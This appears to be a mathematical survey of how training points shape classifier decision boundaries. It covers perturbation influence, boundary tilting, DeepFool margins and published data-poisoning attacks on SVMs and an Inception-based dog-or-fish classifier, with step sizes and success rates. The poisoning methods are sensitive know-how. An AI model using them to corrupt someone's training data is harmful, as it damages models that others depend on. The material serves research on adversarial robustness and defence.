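| Gradient | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Test-input gradient | $-0.275$ | 0 |
| Perturbation influence, training label 1 | 0.014 | $-0.208$ |
| Perturbation influence, training label $-1$ | 0.097 | 0.625 |

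An adversarial example changes the first coordinate, the only one the model uses. An attacker's best shift of a training point is almost entirely in the second coordinate, which the model ignores. Lowering the second coordinate of a point labelled 1 creates a slight negative association between that coordinate and the label. The retrained model therefore gives the coordinate a small negative weight, which lowers the test point's score because its second coordinate is positive. If the attacker instead moved the training point in the adversarial direction, by lowering its first coordinate, the test loss would fall slightly.

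The two gradients are parallel when $s$ is parallel to $\theta$. In this example that happens if the test point's second coordinate is 0. The formula then simplifies to

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}} = \frac{1}{n}\,y\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 - m\,\sigma(m)\big]\,s.$$

Even then they can point in opposite directions, because the bracket changes sign at $m \approx 1.28$. If the model classifies the test point correctly, a training point with the same label should move in the adversarial direction when $m$ is below 1.28 and in the opposite direction when $m$ is above it. These directions are reversed for a training point with the other label.

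In the four-point classifier, the two gradients had opposite signs for every training point, and the four perturbation influences summed to minus the test-input gradient. The perturbation influences have this sum in any logistic regression with an unpenalised offset, so the sum is normal to the boundary even if no individual influence is.

### Which points and directions have the most leverage

Both terms of the formula contain $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.95 for a training point with $m = -3$, which the model confidently gets wrong, and 0.05 for one with $m = 3$. Points with a high training loss therefore tend to have the largest perturbation influence. In the table, the training point labelled $-1$ has a loss of 1.39 and about three times the perturbation influence of the point labelled 1, which has a loss of 0.29. Shifting a point with almost no logistic loss has little effect on the model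 because $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero, whereas under squared loss, shifting a perfectly fitted point could still move the line.

Koh and Liang tested the factor on their classifier for 1s and 7s. They used upweighting influence, which for logistic regression is

$$-y_{\text{test}}\,y\,\sigma(-m_{\text{test}})\,\sigma(-m)\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

Dropping $\sigma(-m)$ made many training images with a true influence close to zero appear influential. Perturbation influence contains the same factor, as well as the inverse Hessian, which is part of $s$.

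The inverse Hessian is the reason why directions of low variance have so much leverage. For logistic regression with a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights,

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\,x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

The curvature along a unit vector $v$ is $\lambda$ plus a weighted average of $(x_i \cdot v)^2$. If the training images barely extend in the direction $v$, the curvature is small and its inverse is large. In the sixteen-point example, the second coordinate is a tenth the size of the first, so the curvature along it is a hundredth as large. The second component of $s$ is therefore ten times the first, even though the test point's second coordinate is only 0.1.

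The weights $\sigma(m_i)\sigma(-m_i)$ are largest for points near the boundary and almost zero for points the model classifies confidently. If a model is confident about nearly all its training images, the few ambiguous ones supply most of the curvature.

For $s$ to be large in a low-variance direction, the test image must also extend in that direction. If a pixel is blank in every training image, its curvature is just $\lambda$, and the corresponding component of $s$ is proportional to the test image's value at that pixel, divided by $\lambda$. This component is large if the test image has ink there and $\lambda$ is small, but zero if the test image is blank there too.

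### Tilted boundaries

Directions of low variance also feature in a dispute about the cause of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes to pixels add up to a large change in the classifier's score, so images with more pixels are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the original score stays the same. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear support vector machine, another classifier with a flat boundary, on each version. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about the same change per pixel.

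On their account, adversarial examples become hard to see when the boundary is tilted, so that $\theta$ has a large component in a direction where the data have little variance. Such a tilt barely affects accuracy. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, turning $\theta$ from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of points. But the boundary then passes very close to the data, so a tiny step in the low-variance direction crosses it.

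Tanay and Griffin tilted a classifier's boundary by replacing 5% of its training images with pure noise. In the original images, the left half was always noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. With suitable regularisation, the normal to the boundary stayed within 3 degrees of the line joining the two class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every noise image, the normal turned by 87 degrees, and barely perceptible perturbations were enough to cross the boundary.

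The logistic formulas suggest a similar mechanism. The noise images are high-loss points, and the inverse Hessian lets them move $\theta$ furthest in the directions where the clean images vary least. Since the test-input gradient lies along $\theta$, it turns with the boundary. At the minimum of the penalised loss,

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(-m_i)\,y_i\,x_i,$$

so the adversarial direction is itself a weighted sum of training images, in which the worst-fitted ones count most. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses a stylised predictor where the connection is especially close. Each training point exposes a separate direction that is irrelevant to the label but to which the predictor is sensitive. The most damaging perturbation of a test input combines all $n$ of these directions.

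Regularisation weakens both kinds of attack. A larger $\lambda$ limits how far $s$ can extend in flat directions and shrinks $\theta$. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* reports that strongly regularised models tend to have smaller gradients with respect to both test inputs and training points. In a neural network trained on 8s and 9s, a stronger penalty on the weights reduced the test-input gradients and the error rate under attack.

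However, the penalty has to apply to the right quantities. Tanay and Griffin also trained a regularised classifier on digit images rescaled so that every direction had the same variance. Its error rate on ordinary test images was 1.5%, but adversarial examples lay at a distance of about $10^{-18}$. Rescaling had put the nearly flat directions on the same scale as the others, so the penalty no longer restrained them.

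### How the boundary moves

So far the comparison has concerned the loss on one test point. To see what happens to the boundary, let $g(x, \theta)$ be the difference between the two highest class scores, so that $g = 0$ on the boundary. For logistic regression, $g = \theta \cdot x$. Suppose retraining changes the parameters by a small amount $D$. A boundary point $x$ then moves a distance $\tau$ along the normal, and the score difference must still be zero at its new position:

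$$0 = g\!\left(x + \tau\,\frac{\nabla_x g}{\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert},\; \theta + D\right) \approx \nabla_\theta g \cdot D + \tau\,\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert.$$

Solving for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau \approx -\frac{\nabla_\theta g \cdot D}{\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert}.$$

A positive $\tau$ means the boundary moves towards the side where $g$ is positive. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derives the corresponding formula for how fast a point's margin changes during training. It evaluates the formula at the nearest boundary point, where $g$ must be differentiable. The denominator makes the boundary move further where $g$ is flat, because the input must change more there to offset a given change in score.

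In the four-point classifier, the boundary is at $x = 0$, where $\nabla_\theta g = (0, 1)$ and $\nabla_x g = 0.6$. Moving the training point at $x = 1$ right by $d$ changes the parameters by about $(-0.02,\, -0.15)d$, so the boundary moves by about $0.15d / 0.6 = 0.25d$.

The test point at 0.2 changes class once the boundary passes it. Its score starts at 0.12 and falls at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.154$ per unit of $d$, so a linear estimate of the score reaches zero at $d = 0.779$. With exact retraining, the point changes class at $d = 0.8$, when the training point has moved from 1 to 1.8.

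The estimate is slightly too small because part of the fall in the score comes from the shrinking slope, $w(d)$. The exact score is $w(d)\,(0.2 - d/4)$, so a smaller slope brings the score closer to zero but cannot change its sign. The linear estimate treats the whole fall as movement towards the boundary. Tracking the boundary itself gives the exact answer, $d = 0.8$, where $0.25d$ reaches 0.2.

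An attacker who changes the test point directly only has to move it just over 0.2 to the left. The training point has to move four times as far because it is one of four. With a thousand points arranged around zero in the same way, one of them would have to move by about 200. So in one dimension, a single training point quickly becomes a poor target as the training set grows. With many dimensions, an attacker can look for directions in which the other points only weakly constrain the model.

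Substituting the gradient estimate for $D$ gives the sensitivity of the boundary to a shift $\delta$ of one training input:

$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta g^\top H^{-1}\left[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\right]\delta}{\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert}.$$

The derivatives of $g$ are evaluated at the boundary point, and the matrix in brackets is evaluated at the training point. Apart from the sign and the denominator, this is perturbation influence with the score difference in place of the test loss. It is computed the same way, with $\nabla_\theta g$ replacing the test-loss gradient in the equation for $s_{\text{test}}$.

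The boundary can also approach a test point without changing its loss. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) constructs such a case for 3s and 7s by replacing the weights $w$ with $w + ku$, where $u$ is a direction in which natural images do not vary, such as edge pixels that are blank in every digit. The scores of ordinary images and the accuracy stay the same. But if $u$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $w$, the margin of every image shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + k^2/\lVert w\rVert^2}$. At $k = 3\lVert w\rVert$, less than a third of the original margin is left. Perturbation influence is a derivative of the test loss, so it would not detect this change.

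### Finding the boundary and predicting its movement

Perturbation influence locates the decision boundary only in the sense of showing how its position depends on the training data. Finding where the boundary is now requires holding the model fixed and searching through test inputs.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, note that computing the exact margin is generally intractable for such networks. They approximate it with DeepFool, a method that treats the class scores as linear around the current input, steps to where the boundary would be if they were, and repeats until the predicted class changes. With two classes, the length of each step is

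$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert\nabla_x g(x)\rVert}.$$

For a linear classifier, one step reaches the decision boundary, and for the test point in the four-point example that step has length $0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2$. A neural network usually requires several steps, and the search may miss the closest part of the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures distances along randomly sampled directions within adversarial subspaces, so its measurements cover more than one nearby point.

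A large perturbation influence does not mean that a test point is close to the boundary. Predicting a flip requires both the current score difference and the rate at which a training shift would change it. For this purpose it is better to differentiate the score difference than the loss. In logistic regression the two derivatives are related by

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta) = -\sigma(-m_{\text{test}})\,\nabla_\theta m_{\text{test}},$$

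where $m_{\text{test}}$ is the test score in favour of the correct label. For a single test point the factor changes only the length of the gradient, so both choices give the same direction for the training shift. They give very different estimates of how far away a flip is. At $m_{\text{test}} = 3$ the loss is 0.049, and it must rise to 0.693 to reach the boundary. Extending its slope in a straight line suggests that the score would have to fall by 13.6, when the true figure is 3. At $m_{\text{test}} = 10$, the same calculation gives more than 15,000.

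The problem is milder in the four-point classifier because squared loss does not flatten this way. Extending the slope of the test loss gives a flip at $d = 0.832$, compared with 0.779 from the score and 0.8 from retraining.

Flat losses also hinder searches over test inputs. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) used the fast gradient sign method to test whether points lay near the boundary. In networks trained well past the lowest test loss, the loss gradients at points far from the boundary were often vanishingly small, and many were computed as exactly zero, which left the method no direction in which to move the point. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* avoids the logistic factor in its attacks on test inputs by maximising $-y f(x)$, where $f$ is the score.

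The choice matters even more with several test points or classes. An attack on the average loss of many test images gives almost no weight to those the model classifies confidently. With more than two classes, the gradient of the usual loss mixes all the classes' scores, while the boundary between two classes depends only on the difference between their scores.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, applied this kind of reasoning to removing training points. They used regularised logistic regression to classify short texts, and computed each training point's influence on the predicted probability instead of the loss. They then added up the largest effects until the total was enough to move the prediction across the threshold. An improved version re-estimated the parameters after each round to try to get a smaller set. For movie reviews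 represented by their words, it found a set for 78% of test reviews, and retraining without that set almost always flipped the prediction. For tweets represented by features from a neural language model, it found a set for 90% of test points, but retraining flipped only 68%.

Predicted probability is still not ideal to differentiate, because its slope with respect to the score, $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, also becomes tiny for confident predictions. A linear estimate can therefore overestimate how many points need to be removed. This may be one reason the improved version needed fewer removals for the movie reviews, 151 on average instead of 247.

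Yang and colleagues also found confident predictions that flipped when relatively few training points were removed. A high score means that the test point is far from the threshold under the current parameters, but those parameters can change if the training data change.

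## Support vector machines and a dog-or-fish network: the first attacks on training images

Security researchers found the perturbation direction before Koh and Liang did, by a different method. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) worked out how to change one training image so that a retrained classifier makes more errors. Earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors. Koh and Liang attacked an image network in 2017, using changes too small to see. In both experiments, the classifier had more weights than training images, which helped the attacker.

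### How a support vector machine responds to one point

A support vector machine scores an input with $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, as logistic regression does, but it trains with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. This loss is zero once the score is at least 1 in the right direction, and it rises in a straight line below that. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big),$$

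where $C$ sets how much the errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. At the minimum, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how hard training point $i$ pulls on the boundary, and it depends on which side of the margin the point lies.

| Group | Position | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | $y f(x) > 1$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
| Margin support vectors | $y f(x) = 1$ | $\alpha$ between 0 and $C$ |
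| Error support vectors | $y f(x) < 1$ | $\alpha = C$ |

Trained on the four points at $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$ with $C = 1$, this classifier gives $f(x) = x$. The points at $-1$ and $1$ are margin support vectors, and the other two are reserve points, so a small shift of either reserve point has no effect. If the point at $1$ moves right by $d$, the boundary moves to $d/2$, halfway between the two support vectors. The test point at $0.2$ changes class at $d = 0.4$, half the shift that least squares required, because two training points set the boundary instead of four.

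At $d = 1$ the moving point reaches the training point at 2. Beyond that it becomes a reserve point, the point at 2 determines the margin instead, and the boundary stays at 0.5 however far the moving point travels. Extrapolating from the derivative at $d = 0$ misses this change and would put the boundary at 5 when $d = 10$.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who adds one point $x_c$ to the training set and chooses its label $y_c$. The attacker then keeps the label fixed and moves the point to raise the total hinge loss on a validation set, a separate collection of labelled images. Once the point is in the training set, moving it is the same mathematical problem as altering an existing training point.

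The attack starts from a copy of an image in one class, with the other class's label. Such a point usually lies on the wrong side of its margin, so it is an error support vector and pulls with the full strength $C$. A small shift $\delta$ then changes the weights directly by $C y_c\,\delta$. The margin support vectors respond by adjusting their own pulls, so the total change is

$$dw = C y_c\,\delta + \sum_{s \in S} y_s x_s\, d\alpha_s,$$

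where $S$ is the set of margin support vectors. The retrained classifier must still satisfy the optimality conditions, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions. They require every margin support vector to stay exactly on the margin and the pulls of the two classes to stay in balance:

$$x_s \cdot dw + db = 0 \;\text{ for every } s \in S, \qquad \sum_{s \in S} y_s\, d\alpha_s = 0.$$

This is a linear system with as many equations as unknowns. Biggio and colleagues solve it by inverting a matrix built from the margin support vectors, then use the chain rule to get the change in validation loss.

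For a flat boundary, the solution also has a simple geometric form. By the margin condition, $dw$ must be perpendicular to the difference between any two margin support vectors. By the balance condition, the adjustments can only add up to a combination of those same differences. The margin support vectors therefore cancel the part of the shift that lies along their differences and leave the rest:

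$$dw = C y_c\,\delta_\perp,$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to all the differences. The boundary can tilt only in directions in which the margin support vectors do not differ from one another. These directions play the same role as the low-variance directions in logistic regression. An attacker has plenty of them when the training set is small. A hundred images of 784 pixels differ from one another in at most 99 dimensions, which leaves at least 685 in which nothing opposes the tilt.

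The equations hold only while each group keeps the same members. When a reserve point reaches the margin, it adds an equation. When the pull of a margin support vector reaches 0 or $C$, that point leaves the set and its equation is removed. The classifier changes continuously through these events, but its rate of change can jump, as it did in the four-point example at $d = 1$. The attack point can also cross to the correct side of its own margin and become a reserve point. Its pull and the derivative are then zero, which halts the search.

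It is difficult to work out in advance how far a step can go before a group changes, so Biggio and colleagues take small steps of constant length. After each step they update the support vector machine with an incremental algorithm, which takes less computation than training from scratch. The approach also works for curved boundaries. A kernel support vector machine replaces the dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$ with another measure of similarity, and the attack needs only the derivative of that measure with respect to the attack point. On two-dimensional artificial data, the search found good local maxima of the validation loss for both a flat boundary and a curved one. With a flat boundary, the loss kept growing as the attack point moved away from the data, so Biggio and colleagues had to confine the point to a box.

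### One mislabelled digit

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on real images using three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. For each pair, they trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images, used 500 more for validation, and measured the error on about 2,000 test images per digit. In their example runs, a single attack image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

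Part of this increase comes from the wrong label. The error at the first step of each run shows how much, because the attack image is then still an unaltered digit with a flipped label. Altering the image raised the error well beyond that level. In repeated runs with more attack images, the error grew steadily with their share of the training set. Results varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small samples.

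The attack images also changed visibly. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened to resemble a 1, the bottom of the 9 became rounder like that of an 8, and the 4 acquired a ring of noise that made it look more like a 0. Each image came to look more like the class it was already labelled as. Anyone checking the data might notice the odd images, and a person labelling the original 7 would not have called it a 1. Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker's need to control labels as an important practical limitation, since trusted people assign the labels in many systems. They also assume that the attacker knows the training data, an assumption they call generally unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

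One image in a training set of about a hundred affects the model far more than one image in a modern data set, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method remained relevant, however, and the International Conference on Machine Learning gave the paper its Test of Time award in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning.

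### The general problem and its link to influence

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put this attack into a form that covers many classifiers. The attacker solves one optimisation problem that contains another:

$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta_D = \arg\min_\theta O_L(D, \theta).$$

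The inner problem is ordinary training on the altered data $D$ with objective $O_L$. In the outer problem, $R_A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and $E_A$ measures how much the attacker has changed the original data $D_0$.

Problems of this kind are hard in general because each candidate data set requires a new training run. Mei and Zhu restrict themselves to convex training objectives and continuous changes to the data, so that they can replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Without constraints, these conditions reduce to a zero gradient: $F(D, \theta) = \nabla_\theta O_L(D, \theta) = 0$. The implicit function theorem then gives the rate at which the trained parameters respond to the data:

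$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial D}.$$

For logistic regression, the matrix to invert is the Hessian of the training objective, which is $nH$ because Mei and Zhu sum the training losses instead of averaging them. The derivative of $F$ with respect to one training input is the matrix $M = \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$. The parameters therefore change at the rate $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}M$, which is the gradient estimate. If the attacker wants to maximise the loss on a test point, multiplying this rate by that loss's gradient gives exactly the perturbation influence.

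Koh and Liang acknowledge this equivalence for continuous data. Mei and Zhu left discrete changes for future work. The replacement estimate also covers discrete changes, but Koh and Liang had not tested it on an attack that uses them.

Mei and Zhu's experiments altered many training points at once to reach a chosen set of weights. In one, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The data consisted of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 features such as word frequencies. Deleting "credit" from every email would work, but would require an effort of 390 on their measure. The gradient method found an attack that required less effort, 232, by making the word less frequent in spam and more frequent in legitimate email until it no longer distinguished them.

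The way the attacker's effort is measured also determines how many points the attack changes. In another experiment, the attacker wanted to hide the downward trend in the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year between 1900 and 2000. The best attack changes nearly every year's figure a little if effort is the sum of squared changes, but only one year's figure if effort is the sum of absolute changes. Hiding the trend of about $-0.1$ days per year then requires changing that one figure by roughly 170 days, which would be easy to notice.

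### Influence with a hinge

The equivalence is less obvious for support vector machines, since the hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink and a second derivative of zero everywhere else. Koh and Liang tested what happens when the influence formula ignores this. They trained a linear support vector machine to separate 1s from 7s, with the objective

$$0.005\,\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i),$$

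and set the derivatives at the kink to zero. For a wrongly classified test image, they compared the predicted effect of removing each of the 100 most influential training images with the effect measured after retraining. The formula considerably overestimated the size of the changes.

This happens because the hinge contributes no curvature to the objective, so the Hessian comes only from the penalty and is 0.01 in every direction. Its inverse multiplies every training gradient by 100, regardless of the other training images. The margin support vectors actually limit how much the weights change, but the formula omits this effect.

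Koh and Liang restored the missing curvature with a smooth version of the loss. Writing $m = y f(x)$,

$$\text{SmoothHinge}(m, t) = t\log\left(1 + e^{(1-m)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. At $t = 0.001$ its curvature at $m = 1$ is 250, but at $m = 1.01$ it is already down to about 0.05. Almost all the curvature therefore comes from points sitting on the margin. Koh and Liang kept the original classifier's weights and used the smooth loss only to calculate influence. The predictions now closely matched retraining on the original hinge loss, with a correlation of 0.95. At $t = 0.1$, where the kink is much more rounded, the correlation was still 0.91.

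Smoothing approximates the result that the optimality conditions give exactly. As $t$ approaches zero, the curvature at the margin grows without limit, and so does the penalty on any change that would push a margin support vector off the margin. In the four-point example, this limit gives the correct rate, with the boundary moving at half the speed of the training point at 1. Smoothing also has the same restriction as the optimality conditions, because it takes the current margin support vectors as given. The retraining test measured the effect of removing images, and Koh and Liang did not report a corresponding test for shifting them.

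### The dog-or-fish attack

Koh and Liang wanted their own attack to change training images in ways that nobody could see. They built a dog-or-fish classifier from Inception v3, a large network already trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, and froze every layer except the last. The frozen layers convert each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer is a logistic regression on those features. They trained the classifier on 900 images of each animal, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

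Because the frozen layers sit between the pixels and the trainable weights, the attack direction has two parts. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image and $J(x)$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to its pixels. By the chain rule,

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}^{\text{pixels}} = J(x)^\top\, \mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}^{\text{features}}.$$

The formula for logistic regression, applied to features instead of pixels, gives the direction in which the training image's features should move. The network's derivatives then convert this into a direction for the pixels.

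The attacker takes a step of size 0.02 in the sign of the pixel direction, brings any pixel outside the permitted range back into it, retrains the last layer, and repeats this 100 times for each test image. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels. The altered image must round to the same levels as the original, so the permitted range extends no more than half a level from each original value.

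Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 correctly classified test images separately. For 335 of them (57%), altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. They described this as the first demonstration, to their knowledge, that visually indistinguishable changes to training data could defeat an otherwise accurate neural network.

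The rounding rule makes the changes invisible, but it also limits the threat. An altered image saved as an ordinary 8-bit file would be identical to the original, so the attack works only if the training program receives the altered values at higher precision. The result is better evidence of how sensitive the retrained classifier is than of what an outsider could achieve by putting pictures online.

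### Small changes in pixels, large changes in features

The altered training images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class mean when measured in pixels, but by about the full corresponding distance in the feature space. Koh and Liang point out that inspecting the features might therefore expose the attack, even though inspecting the photographs would reveal nothing.

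In a related experiment, Koh and Liang altered a single training image to raise the average loss over 30 photographs of one dog in various poses and settings. After retraining, the classifier labelled 16 of the 30 as fish. The code for this attack, in notebook.community's *Attacking multiple test images at once*, shows a largest pixel change of half an 8-bit level. The overall length of the change was 93% of the maximum this limit allows, so nearly every pixel moved about as far as it could. The features moved by 11.1, compared with an average distance of 12.9 between a fish image and the fish average.

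The features of the altered image, which was labelled "fish", barely moved towards the dogs, though such a move might be expected as a way to shift the boundary past them. The distance to the average dog fell only from 11.6 to 11.3, while the distance to the average fish rose from 13.0 to 14.0. Most of the movement was in other directions, which fits Koh and Liang's explanation that the attack moves a training image in a direction of low variance, where the model then overfits.

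The frozen layers also turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity, but here the attacker uses it to move a training point in the feature space where the decision boundary will form.

### The ambiguous image

The training image used to flip the predictions for the 16 dog photographs contains both a dog and a fish. The original classifier gave its label a probability of 77%, the lowest of any training image; the next lowest was 90%. Koh and Liang conclude that ambiguous or mislabelled images make effective targets, because their high loss gives them a strong influence on the model.

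The gap is larger in loss than in probability. The image whose correct label had a probability of 77% had a loss of 0.26, about 65 times the average of 0.004 over all 1,800 training images. Its pull, the probability of the wrong label, was 0.23 before the attack.

After the attack and retraining, that probability rose to 0.67, and the classifier now misclassified the altered training image, although it still got the other 1,799 right. In line with the $\theta$ term of the logistic formula, the image now pulled nearly three times as hard as before, in a direction the attacker had chosen, and accuracy on the 30 dog photographs fell from 100% to 47%. Training accuracy was 99.9%, which would hardly have alerted anyone.

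### Why freezing the layers helps the attacker

Because only the last layer is trained and its weights are penalized, the loss is strictly convex, so the assumptions behind perturbation influence hold. Retraining is also quick enough to make correcting the direction after every step practical.

Freezing also fixes the features, so retraining cannot move a training image from the place the attacker chose for it in feature space. Retraining can only change the classifier's flat decision boundary.

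The number of weights also matters. The last layer had 2,048 weights and the training set only 1,800 images, so the training images had no component in at least 248 directions of feature space. Only the penalty supplied curvature in those directions, as with pixels that are blank in every digit. The penalty was only 0.001 in the code for the attack on the 30 photographs, which gave the attacker great leverage when the target image had a component in those directions. Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder as the number of training images grows.

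*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the dog-or-fish task with a simpler method that does not use influence. The researchers altered an image of one animal until its features nearly matched those of a target image of the other animal, then added it to the training set, still correctly labeled. The classifier had enough weights to fit every training image, and fitting the altered one led it to give the target the same label. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets. Retraining turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, but test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

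Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with Koh and Liang's 57%, but the conditions differed. Shafahi and colleagues added a training image, while Koh and Liang altered an existing one. Shafahi and colleagues also describe Koh and Liang's limit as two levels out of 255, and their own attack still succeeded every time under that limit, but Koh and Liang's actual limit was half a level. The comparison does suggest that the task is easy to attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) also reached 100%, using a third method. It flipped all ten targeted fish images by adding one altered dog image to the training data of a smaller network, again with only the last layer trainable. When every layer is trained, the network can correct the features of a poisoned image instead of moving the boundary, and a single poisoned image failed in the case Shafahi and colleagues examined.

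## Image networks: measuring how the boundary depends on training points

When training adjusts every layer of a network, no short formula describes the decision boundary or how it responds to a change in the data. Researchers can still measure both by training a network, searching for the boundary around a sample of images, then changing the training data, retraining and repeating the search. These measurements do not use influence, so they provide an independent measure of how much the boundary depends on its training points.

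### Locating the boundary with DeepFool

The usual search method is the repeated linearisation from the logistic section, which comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. With two classes and a score difference $g(x)$, the step from the current input $x_i$ is

$$r_i = -\frac{g(x_i)}{\lVert\nabla g(x_i)\rVert^2}\,\nabla g(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i.$$

The procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With more than two classes, let $g_k$ be the predicted class's score minus the score of class $k$. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each class $k$ as $|g_k|/\lVert\nabla g_k\rVert$ and steps towards the closest boundary. The class across that boundary may not have the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can be closer if its $g_k$ has a larger gradient.

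Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and $g(x) = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 1$. From a point at distance 2 from the centre, DeepFool's steps lead to distances of 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. They approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to reach the other side. From a point inside the circle, at distance 0.5 from the centre, the first step has length 0.75 and overshoots the boundary, so the search stops and gives a margin of 0.75 instead of the true 0.5.

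Any perturbation that changes the class is at least as long as the margin, so the length of DeepFool's perturbation is an upper bound on the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't guarantee that DeepFool finds the shortest perturbation, but its perturbations were slightly shorter than those from Szegedy and colleagues' much slower optimisation, and it usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison exaggerates DeepFool's advantage, because the sign method limits the largest pixel change, not the length, and used one $\varepsilon$ for all images. On smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller than the sign method's when measured by the largest pixel change.

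The choice of method matters when comparing boundaries before and after a change in the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on adversarial examples and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the sign method. The sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Margins in chosen directions

The ordinary margin gives only the distance to the nearest point of the boundary. To learn more about the boundary's shape, one can restrict the search to a subspace $S$, a chosen set of directions and their combinations. For a linear classifier, the margin within $S$ is

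$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert P_S \nabla g\rVert},$$

where $P_S$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in $S$. If $S$ contains a tenth of the gradient's length, the margin within $S$ is ten times the ordinary margin. If $S$ contains none of it, no change within $S$ can reach the boundary. For a network, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, confined DeepFool to a subspace by projecting the gradients onto it before each step.

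In $d$ dimensions, the gradient's component along a random direction is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length, so the boundary is about $\sqrt{d}$ times further away in that direction than along the gradient. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this factor is 388. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the same scaling holds for curved boundaries if they are flat enough near the image. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary and still keep its class when someone adds random noise.

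Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) relied mainly on margins within subspaces in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They first tested the approach on artificial data with a known answer. Each of 10,000 training points had 100 coordinates, of which one determined the label and the other 99 were random noise. A random rotation then mixed the coordinates so that the network's design could not favour any of them. The table gives the median margins of 1,000 points for a network with ten hidden layers and for logistic regression.

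| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three random directions within the noise | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions among all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

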